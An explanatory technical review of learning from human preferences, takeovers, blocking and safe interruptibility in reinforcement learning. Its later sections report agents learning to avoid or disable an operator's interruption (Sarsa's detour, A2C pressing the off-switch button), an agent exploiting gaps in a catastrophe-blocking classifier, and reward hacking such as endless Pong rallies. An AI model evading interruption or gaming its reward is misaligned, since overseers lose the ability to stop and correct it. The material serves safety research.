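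Human answers were usually somewhat less useful than simulated answers computed from the true reward, but in the racing game Enduro they helped the agent beat a learner with access to the game's score. A learner exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, and people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

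The more striking results were on tasks with no ready-made reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. However, the researchers made those comparisons themselves, and each result with human labels on the standard tasks came from a single run.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring, though they did not measure this. They also tested comparisons and scores as training targets, using simulated answers. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where rewards vary widely in size, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

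The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the agent later reached situations the reward model had not been trained to evaluate. In an early case of reward hacking, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### Dropping the separate reward model

In language models, the state is a prompt x and the action is an answer y. The usual goal is a high predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, and a coefficient κ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result, that the best policy for this goal multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/κ) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. (They write β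 for κ.) Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = κ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + κ log Z(x)

The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical to compute. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of their rewards. The comparison loss then contains only the two policies, and ordinary supervised training can minimise it without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 10%. If training raises the preferred answer to 20% and lowers the other to 5%, the implied rewards differ by 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69, and the predicted chance of preferring the first answer is 67%.

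Rafailov and colleagues found that direct preference optimization matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on a reward model in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes its training as simpler and more stable. But in its basic form the method learns from a fixed set of comparisons, as did the Pong agent that rallied endlessly. The risk of a similar failure is probably smaller for a language model that stays close to its reference policy than for a game-playing agent that starts from nothing.

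### What a comparison leaves out

Comparisons record which clip a person prefers but not by how much, so a clip worth 11 and a clip worth 100 get the same label when compared with one worth 10. This matters when the agent has to weigh risks. Suppose it can have 11 for certain or toss a coin between 10 and 100. The coin toss is better, since it is worth 55 on average. But a reward model that scores 10, 11 and 100 as 0, 1.5 and 2 fits the comparisons and still favours the certain 11, because the coin toss scores only 1 on average.

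Comparisons do carry some information about how much better one option is than another. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that under the Bradley-Terry model, larger differences produce choice probabilities closer to 0 or 1. If people preferred 11 to 10 in 73% of trials and 100 to 10 in all of them, the percentages would show which difference was larger. A perfectly consistent judge therefore reveals less about the size of differences than one whose choices vary when the options are close. In practice each pair usually gets one label, so the model has to combine evidence from similar pairs, and how well that works depends on how it generalises.

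Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't determine the zero point of the reward, because adding 1 to the reward of every step doesn't change which clip is preferred. But if the agent can end an episode early, the added reward gives it a reason to keep going. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because they had already made all episodes the same length, to keep early endings from revealing information about the task.

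Rare rewards cause a different problem, because a judge who looks only at the score will call most pairs a tie. If a point comes at random once in 100 steps on average, 98% of pairs of single steps contain no point, compared with about 60% of pairs of 25-step clips. This fits what Christiano and colleagues saw with simulated judges on Atari, where ties were fairly common in games with sparse rewards but never a large majority. A tie still trains the model to give the two clips equal totals, but thousands of ties between clips without points won't teach the agent where the points are.

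Recent work has tried richer labels. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets people mark two states as equivalent and gives those answers their own weight in the loss, so engineers can decide how much ties should count. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses whole-number labels for how strongly the person prefers the chosen answer. The strength sets a margin, the gap that training should put between the two answers. By default the margins are evenly spaced, so a strength of 3 gets three times the margin of a strength of 1. That spacing is an assumption, because the person has only put the levels in order. For example, if a choice between answers worth 10 and 11 gets a strength of 1, and a choice between answers worth 10 and 100 gets a strength of 3, the margins differ by a factor of 3 but the true gaps differ by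 a factor of 90.

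## Learning from human takeovers

When a person takes over the controls, the decision to step in is a judgement, and what the person does next is a demonstration. Either can be poor, and learning methods differ mainly in which one they rely on. A method may treat a takeover as a correct action to copy, as a judgement that the preceding behaviour was bad, as a preference for the person's action over the agent's, or as a hint about where to explore.

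### One takeover, four updates

Suppose the USB plug again hangs just above its socket and slightly to the left. The arm pushes straight down, and the plug catches on the rim. The operator takes over, slides the plug to the right in two small movements, and hands back control. The arm then lowers the plug and presses it in, which earns a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

HG-DAgger, an algorithm by Kelly and colleagues, copies the operator. DAgger asks for labels after the fact, which Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, consider unnatural in driving and robotics, where timing matters. With HG-DAgger, the person simply takes control when the policy misbehaves. Each human action a_h joins the dataset D along with the state s in which it occurred, and the learner retrains by behaviour cloning on everything collected so far:

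D ← D ∪ {(s, a_h)}

Training therefore makes sliding more likely when the plug is on the rim. But the new data does not include the push that put it there, and the update does not make that push less likely.

RLIF, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, learns from the decision to step in. Its reward is

r = −1 for the agent's last transition before a takeover, and 0 for every other transition

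An off-policy learner (RLPD in the experiments) then maximises this reward in the usual way. The push gets −1, while shifting right from the same position leads to no takeover and gets 0, so the policy learns to shift. The slides also get 0, however clumsy they were. The method assumes that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is a poor model of driving, but the decision to brake shows that something had already gone wrong.

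If the mistake came earlier, ordinary value updates carry the penalty back to it. An action two steps before the penalised one gets a value of −0.81, provided the policy would go on to repeat the same sequence. RLIF needs no task reward, but without one, an arm that hovers harmlessly scores a perfect 0 unless the operator steps in because nothing is happening. The method also trains the agent to avoid takeovers, which conflicts with safe interruptibility when people take over for reasons unrelated to the task.

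A takeover also sets two actions side by side. On the rim, the operator slid the plug when the policy would have kept pressing. The Bradley-Terry formula can express this as a comparison between two actions in one state:

P(a_h ≻ a_π | s) = exp(Q(s, a_h)) / [exp(Q(s, a_h)) + exp(Q(s, a_π))]

If Q is 0.5 for sliding and 0.6 for pressing, the predicted probability that the operator chooses sliding is 47.5%. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the loss −log P raises sliding to 0.553 and lowers pressing to 0.548, which reverses their order. PVP, a method by Peng and colleagues, builds a preference for human actions into the loss that trains the value estimates. Learning from preferences requires less of the operator than copying does, because sliding only has to be better than pressing. Like copying, though, it does not address the original push.

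Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, treat the slides as something worth trying. Their method adds a small bonus b to every transition under human control, and the task reward decides in the end whether the action was any good. It trains two critics, which are networks that estimate action values:

Q_task(s, a) → r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) → r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The arrow points to the target for each estimate, a′ is an action drawn from the current policy, and b is zero when the agent is in control. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_opt, and a copying term with a weight of 0.1 pulls it slightly towards the operator's actions. When b is 0.1, the two slides have task values of 0.73 and 0.81 and optimistic values of 0.83 and 0.91. The push has the same value in both critics, 0.9⁴ = 0.66, because both targets use Q_task for the value of the next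 step.

A single critic trained on the reward and the bonus together would go wrong here. Its value for the rim position would include both bonuses, and the next update would pass them back to the push:

0.66 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.83

Shifting the plug correctly from the start is worth only 0.81, so the policy would learn to jam the plug because a human then takes over.

In a simple navigation task on a 20 × 20 grid, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that a single critic overvalued the cells the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. In simulated robot tasks, the version with two critics worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a single critic failed at the high end of that range. The bonus's effect should also fade as takeovers become rarer, because training samples the replay buffer evenly, but this can be slow. If people control 20% of the first 5,000 steps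 and none of the next 5,000, bonus transitions still make up 10% of the buffer.

### How people take over

Each of these updates depends on an assumption about people: that their actions are good (copying), that their timing points to the mistake (RLIF), or that they do better than the agent would have (the preference update). Teegavarapu and colleagues tested such assumptions on eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL, the method used in the RAM and USB experiments. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, some 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers judged the participants' decisions using value estimates, V* and Q*, from a strong reference policy they trained for each task.

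If people react to single bad actions, the agent's action at the moment of a takeover should look unusually poor. It didn't. Compared with the best available action, it was about as good as the agent's actions at other times. What differed was progress over the last k steps:

progress = V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k})

Progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere for all eight people. The rule that best predicted their decisions triggers when the value has fallen by more than 0.158 over nine steps. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a drop of that size is like going from 22 steps away from the goal to 44, so the rule detects setbacks more than pauses.

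On held-out data, the progress-based rule caught 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on the quality of the current action caught 45%, with 11% of its predictions correct. Progress is the better predictor, but it leaves most of the timing unexplained. The result may be partly circular, because the study describes participants as stepping in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do so, the finding is weaker evidence of what people do unprompted.

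The corrections were often poor. The researchers converted each action value into a number of steps to the goal and divided it by the number for the best action:

score = log Q*(s, a) / log Q*(s, a*)

For example, if the best action is worth 0.82 and the person's action is worth 0.53, the person is about 63 steps from the goal instead of 20, and the score is roughly 3.2. Actions during takeovers averaged 3.16, compared with 1.91 for demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the task moved backwards. Depending on the participant, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a learner that treated every takeover as a preference for the human action would be wrong in 30% to 48% of cases. These figures depend on a learned value function, which is probably least accurate in the awkward positions where people take over. The participants also used a simplified interface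 that did not let them rotate the robot's hand freely.

Finally, people may have pursued a different solution from the agent's, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy was learning to grasp it from the right. This is the least certain finding. The finished policy's actions had higher values than the human actions in the same states. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this gap to different solutions, because people and policies both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. But values also fall when a task takes longer, so a slower version of the same solution could produce the same gap.

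The timing of takeovers isn't very repeatable either. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, over half of the marks differed across viewings by more than ten frames, or a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. At ten actions per second, that is a gap of 33 actions, so RLIF would penalise a different action each time. However, the operators were watching recordings, and might be more consistent with a real robot in front of them.

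Late takeovers also make poor training data. If a person grabs the controls just before a robot hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the path. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* measured the effect of delay on HG-DAgger with a simulated humanoid, using datasets of equal size. The mean reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,344 with high delay. Episodes ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low. The humanoid is too hard for people to control, so a trained policy acted as the expert.

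### Making use of poor corrections

Copying corrections works well when the corrections are good. With simulated operators that always succeeded, Teegavarapu and colleagues found HG-DAgger competitive with their own method. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained real robot arms on eight tasks with human operators, and HG-DAgger was clearly ahead for the first ten minutes. But operators fumbled in a task where the robot hangs a decorative knot on a small hook, and the HG-DAgger policy's success rate later dropped to 40% as the fumbled attempts accumulated in the data.

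RLIF avoids this by disregarding the quality of the actions. In a simulation of a hopping robot, an expert with about 15% of the reference score produced an RLIF policy that scored 108, compared with 25 for HG-DAgger, on a scale where 100 is the reference. But the simulated experts were bad at acting and excellent at judging. They usually stepped in whenever a separate, much better value function rated their action above the agent's by a set margin. Luo and colleagues make this trade explicit in a bound on how far the learned policy π falls short of the best policy π*:

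V(π*) − V(π) ≤ min[V(π*) − V(π_ref), V(π*) − V(π_exp)] + δε / (1 − γ)

Here π_ref is the policy behind the expert's judgement, π_exp is the policy the expert acts with, δ is the margin, and ε is how often the learned policy departs from these two. If a perfect policy scores 100, π_ref scores 95 and π_exp scores 15, the first term of the bound is 5. The first term of the matching bound for DAgger uses only π_exp, so it is 85. RLIF's advantage depends on the expert's judgement being good. When the simulated experts stepped in at random, RLIF's average score for rotating a pen with a robot hand fell from 78 to 35.

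These experts reacted to single bad actions, unlike the eight participants. The evidence with real people is mixed. With one experienced operator, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and succeeded every time. In a test by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. HIL-SERL also failed, even though it had the task reward, so the short training may partly explain RLIF's failure.

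Zhao and colleagues keep the copying but limit it state by state. Their method, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to the human actions in each state, with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s), and requires the policy's action to stay within a multiple m of that spread:

‖π(s) − μ(s)‖ ≤ m σ(s)

The policy has to stay close to people's actions where they act consistently, as when picking up the knot, but has more freedom to follow its own value estimates where they vary, as when hanging it on the hook. In practice, the squared distance is allowed to reach 6σ + 0.1, so the limit is 0.22 if σ is 0.02 and 1.3 if σ is 0.2.

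A weight λ(s) enforces the limit through the policy's loss:

L(π) = [−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − μ(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s))

The weight λ rises while the policy is outside the limit and falls once it is inside. At λ = 3, imitation gets three quarters of the total weight, and at λ = 0.3 it gets 23%. When the arm learned to open a cabinet, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled around 0.3, so training moved from mostly imitation to mostly reinforcement learning. With a fixed weight of 0.5 on another task, the policy improved just as fast at first but got worse as more poor corrections arrived.

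SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, it succeeded in all 15 test trials, compared with about half for HG-DAgger and none for HIL-SERL. One operator supervised all the methods on each task, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves it unclear whether the results hold for other operators. In the only test of operator skill, a skilled and an unskilled operator each trained an arm to push a T-shaped block. SiLRI succeeded in about 74% of attempts and HG-DAgger in 63%, and HG-DAgger's results varied more between the two operators.

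SiLRI's main weakness is that it treats consistency as a sign of quality. An operator who makes the same mistake every time has a small σ, so the limit would keep the policy close to that mistake. Conversely, operators may vary because several actions work equally well.

Takeovers are harder still on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. In *ROVE* (2026), operators wear a motion-capture suit and a headset, and must match their posture to the robot's before taking control. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hands back, or spend time adjusting. The policy trained with HG-DAgger copied the hesitation and did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations.

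ROVE divides each takeover into an adaptation stage, when the operator is getting used to the robot's position, and a recovery stage, when the task moves forward again. Each step carries a penalty of 1 until the task succeeds, and a penalty of 500 applies when the robot fails on its own and when adaptation ends. If recovery takes 40 steps, the state at the start of recovery has a value of about −40, and the state at the end of adaptation has a value of about −540. ROVE thus treats the operator's hesitation as part of the failure and only the recovery as a good example.

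Similar situations can still lead to very different results, depending on who was in control and how well they did. ROVE handles this with a lopsided loss for its value function V. If V̂ is the return computed from a recording, the loss is

L = |τ − 1[V̂ < V(s)]| (V̂ − V(s))²

where the bracket equals 1 if the recorded return is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this gives the average. Suppose half the recordings from some state are worth −40 and half −540. The average is −290, but at τ = 0.9 the estimate is −90, much closer to what a good recovery achieves. The system then labels each stretch of action as better or worse than this estimate, trains the policy on all of them with their labels, and prompts it for the better kind.

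Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. ROVE also had the best average among the methods tested, including RECAP, which learns from experience in a similar way. The tests used real takeovers on a real robot, but covered only two tasks.

Q-OIL gives all corrections the same bonus and relies on the task reward to separate good ones from bad. This is simpler but requires enough practice for the reward to appear. In the test with four people, Q-OIL beat the other methods and needed fewer takeovers. A single person then supervised it on three tasks with a real arm, where its success rate was 10% to 50% higher than that of the alternatives. On a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, it succeeded in half of 30 trials, while a version without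 the bonus never succeeded. Q-OIL needed 17 takeovers during that training, and the other version needed 36. These results all favor Q-OIL, but only a handful of operators supplied the corrections.

### Handling late and inconsistent timing

Zhang and colleagues' method, GAINS, keeps RLIF's penalty of 1 for the transition before a takeover and adds a reward of 10 for success. If an operator steps in at different moments, the same action in the same state can lead to quite different returns. A single expected value doesn't show this variation, so GAINS predicts a set of quantiles of the return instead. For example, one outcome in ten falls below the 10% quantile.

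To train the estimate for quantile τ, the method weights errors differently in each direction:

L_τ(e) = |τ − 1[e < 0]| H(e)

The error e is the target minus the prediction. H is the square of e up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. For the 10% quantile, the loss penalizes predicting too high nine times as heavily as predicting too low by the same amount, which pushes the estimate down towards bad outcomes. The usual threshold is 1. GAINS sets it to 10, the size of the success reward, so that a rare success has a strong effect on learning.

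To choose an action, GAINS samples several candidates, drops the top 30% of the predicted returns for each, and averages the rest. Suppose the estimates are −1, 2, 9, 10 and 10 for a bold push, and 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6 for a gentle one. The bold push has the higher average, 6.0 against 5.6. Dropping the top estimate for each push lowers the averages to 5.0 and 5.5, so GAINS chooses the gentle one.

In simulation, people decided when to step in, but trained policies supplied the corrections. GAINS succeeded 94% of the time at arranging boxes, far more often than RLIF and HIL-SERL. Its clearest wins were on that task and on straightening a rope, the only two tasks for which the researchers had used GAINS to train the correcting policies. Every method received the same corrections, but they may have suited GAINS best. On the two easier tasks, a method that imitates the better actions did about as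 well as GAINS.

With human corrections on two real-robot tasks, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes, while RLIF did poorly at inserting a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the hand blocked the operator's view, which made takeovers late or inaccurate. That is plausible, but none of the experiments varied only the consistency of the timing, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from handling inconsistent timing and how much from more cautious behaviour in general.

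*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* has the operator rate how late each takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent. Its method, LfDI, uses these ratings to compare stretches of behaviour up to 30 steps long. A stretch that ended in a level-3 takeover must have contained more error than an uninterrupted stretch under an operator who would have stepped in at level 2. If the takeover came at a lower level than the other operator would have waited for, the two stretches can't be ranked, because an operator who waits until level 3 may allow more error than a level-1 takeover involves.

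LfDI feeds these comparisons into the Bradley-Terry formula, with total cost in place of total reward, and so learns a cost c(s, a) for each action. The comparisons alone were not enough. A policy trained with them alone crashed or left the road in 99% of highway episodes. LfDI therefore also adds random noise to expert actions and trains the cost to equal the size of the noise. The policy then minimises

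L(π) = c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a_h‖²

The cost applies in every state, while the copying term applies only where a person was in control. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the early drift off the path, even though the operator never demonstrated how to correct it.

Real people supervised a simulated car for this test, although the paper does not say how many. On the highway, the LfDI policy crashed or left the road in 34% of episodes, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, and travelled almost twice as far. A method that simply treats the moments before a takeover as bad failed in every episode. The gains were smaller at an intersection, where LfDI completed the turn about as often as HG-DAgger and 40% of episodes ended early instead of 45%. The highway test used over 2,200 takeovers, and the researchers asked the drivers to take over later as the policy improved, so some of the delay in takeovers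 was deliberate. With less accurate labels, LfDI's highway failure rate rose to 58%, still lower than HG-DAgger's.

Researchers can also change how operators behave. Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in at every small mistake slowed training and made the policy dependent on help, so they wrote rules for their operators. The operator completes the first three to five episodes, then lets the robot run until time is up, even if it goes badly off course. If it goes wrong twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier the next time. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. Operators could not follow the rules strictly, but they used them as a guide for every method in the comparison.

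Such rules suit a learner that has a task reward, because the reward still reflects the failure when nobody steps in. They would give RLIF a wrong training signal, because when an operator deliberately lets a robot wander off, the robot's worst behaviour gets a reward of 0, the same as its best.

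## Blocking and interrupting an agent while it learns

A person usually takes over after something has gone wrong. That may be fine for a jammed plug, but some actions do irreversible damage, and a person has to block those before they happen. Trial and error alone won't prevent them, because the agent learns that an action is bad by trying it or something similar.

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues placed a person between the agent and its environment. They call an action catastrophic if the overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian.

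### Training a classifier to do the blocking

Saunders and colleagues tested the idea on three Atari games. The game first runs slowly while a person watches every frame. At each step the agent proposes an action a in state s. The person allows the action if it is acceptable. If it is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action a* to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the usual reward. The system stores every pair (s, a) with a label showing whether the person blocked the action.

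After 4.5 hours the game pauses, and an image-recognition network called the Blocker learns to predict the person's labels. It scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above a threshold. The threshold is low because missing a catastrophe is much worse than stopping a harmless move. If it were 0.1 and the scores were accurate probabilities, the Blocker would stop a move with an 11% chance of being catastrophic, and about nine in ten such blocks would be unnecessary. If the threshold is too low, the agent can't learn the game at all. The Blocker also learns to imitate the person's choice of replacement action. It then takes over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, while the game runs at full speed with nobody watching.

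Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers picked outcomes to forbid. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A last-moment correction can prevent each of these, so the two authors of the paper who served as overseers needed no skill at the games. Many real accidents can't be prevented this way. Even in Pong, the mistake that loses a point often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost, when an overseer would have no obvious reason to step in.

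Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, blocking reduced the death rate from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000, which fell short of the goal of learning without a single catastrophe.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the penalty would be enough without the blocking. A person blocked the agent at first, and after that it received only penalties. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalties were larger than the most reward the agent could earn in an episode. The agent still kept causing catastrophes at a low rate.

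In Pong, the cause appears to be forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties, and further training can then weaken what it learned from them. After the agent mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that always chose its most probable action attempted about eight catastrophes per 100 episodes while it was learning, and none after the researchers stopped its training. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs the Blocker permanently. In Pong, the same Blocker also worked for agents that had not supplied its training data, including one that the researchers first rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

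### Wrong labels and rare catastrophes

The first Blocker for Road Runner kept deaths low for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an unprotected agent, because the agent had found cases that the Blocker's classifier misjudged. Testing the Blocker on held-out data could easily miss this problem, since those data come from the agent's early play, and later play drifts towards actions that earn more reward and that the classifier fails to block.

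Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a factor of 20. A few wrong labels can matter this much because catastrophes are rare. If 20,000 frames contain 120 catastrophes and the overseer misses 12 of them, only 0.06% of the labels are wrong, but the classifier is trained to treat a tenth of the catastrophes as safe. Checking labels is worthwhile, but the factor of 20 may not carry over to other tasks, because this was one before-and-after comparison in one game and retraining by itself can change which cases a network misses.

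Rarity also determines how long a person has to watch. Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, the total time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. ρ was only 166 because the agent was new and kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the 120 examples from an agent that already avoided the zone would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of continuous watching.

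Better learning algorithms could make oversight take longer, since an agent that quickly learns to avoid catastrophes produces few examples of them. Oversight also takes longer when dangers appear late in a task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year.

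An agent can save time by asking for help only in unfamiliar situations. In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the agent pauses for approval with probability pᶠ, where f is the number of questions it has already asked in similar surroundings. With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. With a more cautious p = 0.99, it asks 60% of the time even after 50 questions. The agent offers two possible actions, and the person chooses one, accepts either or rejects both. These answers train the policy directly as comparisons, so the agent has no penalty to avoid.

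Frye and Feige tested this on small grids, using a program that gave perfect answers in place of a person. Counting earlier questions works on these grids, but in a richer world two similar-looking places may not be equally dangerous. Saunders and colleagues, who suggest related ideas, point out that a rule for when to ask must be as reliable as the Blocker itself and never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

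### Interruptions that carry no lesson

Interruptions can teach an agent about its task even though, unlike blocks, they are not meant to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

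Their remedy is to make the interruption a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. While the stop button is pressed, the robot follows an interruption policy π_INT, such as standing still, instead of its own policy π. The probability of each action becomes

INT(π)(a | s) = θI(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a | s)

I(s) is 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 in states that don't, but it can also take values in between. The factor θ is the probability that the robot obeys.

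A learner is safely interruptible if, for any rule I for when to interrupt and any interruption policy, θ, which scales the probability of interruption, can rise towards 1 on some schedule while the learner's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. The agent eventually behaves as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The definition compares the two policies from the situations the interrupted agent reaches.

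For Q-learning, Orseau and Armstrong prove this under several conditions:

- The number of states is finite, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. Updates therefore shrink, though not so fast that learning stalls.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while the share of random moves in its own policy falls to zero.

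The last condition is why θ can't be 1 from the start. If it were, and the operator stopped the robot every time it reached a certain doorway, the robot would never find out what lay beyond. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t counts the steps so far. After a million steps θ is 0.93, so at each step the robot still has a 7% chance of following its own policy while the button is pressed, which would be unacceptable for an emergency stop. The schedule has to work even for an operator who interrupts constantly, so a real robot could probably use a faster one. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster while keeping some guarantee.

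### A direct route and a detour

The proof for Q-learning doesn't extend to Sarsa, a similar on-policy algorithm. Q-learning builds its target from the best next action, while Sarsa uses the next action a′ that the agent actually takes:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose a delivery robot can take a detour worth 0.8 or a direct route through a corridor. In the corridor, the robot gets a reward of 1 for continuing and 0 for stopping. The operator makes it stop on half of its trips through the corridor. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

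Both algorithms learn that going on is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, but they value entering the corridor differently. Sarsa averages over what happens next and gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the robot learns to avoid the operator by taking the detour. Q-learning uses the value of the better action, which is 1, so the robot keeps to the direct route.

Safe Sarsa makes a small change to Sarsa by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has imposed a different action. Once that policy has learned to continue, the value of the direct route returns to 1.

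Safe interruptibility deliberately gives up some reward for this neutrality. As long as the interruptions continue, the direct route earns the robot an average of 0.5 per trip, 0.3 less than the detour would. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses such problems with causal diagrams, notes more generally that ignoring how overrides work is usually suboptimal for the agent.

Orseau and Armstrong also answer the argument that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown because being shut down lowers its expected reward. They construct an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for it. The proof shows that intelligence alone does not make an agent resist shutdown, although no computer could run this particular agent.

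### Which action goes into the record

The corridor result depends on a record-keeping detail. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study it with a modified-action Markov decision process. This is the usual description of a reinforcement learning task plus the probability P_A(a | π, s) that action a actually happens when the agent has policy π in state s.

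When the operator stops the robot in the corridor, the system can record either the action that happened, "stop", or the action the robot proposed, "go on". The example so far has assumed the first. If the system records the proposal, "go on" appears to give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Its value falls to 0.5, which lowers the value of entering the corridor, so Q-learning takes the detour too. Q-learning is supposed to learn about properties of the corridor, such as a door that sticks, and with this record it can't distinguish the interruption from one of them.

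Saunders and colleagues deliberately record and penalize the action that the agent proposed, even though the game carried out a different one. The same mismatch between action and outcome probably arises when somebody picks up a robot and carries it away, because none of the robot's own actions would have had that effect.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) encountered this detail in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments. In the off-switch environment, an agent walks through a warehouse to a goal with a reward of 50 and loses 1 per step. One cell in a narrow corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent until the episode ends at step 100. A button off the direct path disables this interruption. If the direct path took 10 steps, the agent would receive either 40 or −100 with equal probability, an average of −30. If pressing the button added 4 steps, the agent would receive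 36 by pressing it first.

The researchers trained two deep reinforcement learning agents for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, avoided this only after the researchers changed its code to learn from the executed action instead of the proposed one. They also turned off its multi-step returns, the same kind that DQfD uses. Multi-step returns reflect what happened during training, including any interruption, and can make an off-policy learner behave partly like an on-policy one. The reported results leave out the worst quarter of the training runs.

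The difference depends on the equation that the algorithm solves in the long run, and in particular on whether that equation uses the actions the agent would have chosen or the actions that took place. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether learning is on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt show that this isn't quite right, since Safe Sarsa is on-policy and still learns to ignore interruptions.

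The experiments compared four algorithms on three tasks. One was a version of the off-switch environment. In another, drinking a flask of whisky earns a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random, so it struggles to reach a much larger reward.

In the third task, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and it can exploit a flaw in the reward in both. It receives 0 in simulation and 2 in reality for doing the task as intended, and 1 in simulation and 3 in reality for exploiting the flaw. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

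| Algorithm | Task with a simulated check | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses the real task and tries to exploit the flaw openly | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | Chooses the real task and tries to exploit the flaw openly | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Avoids the real task and exploits the simulated one | Yes | No |
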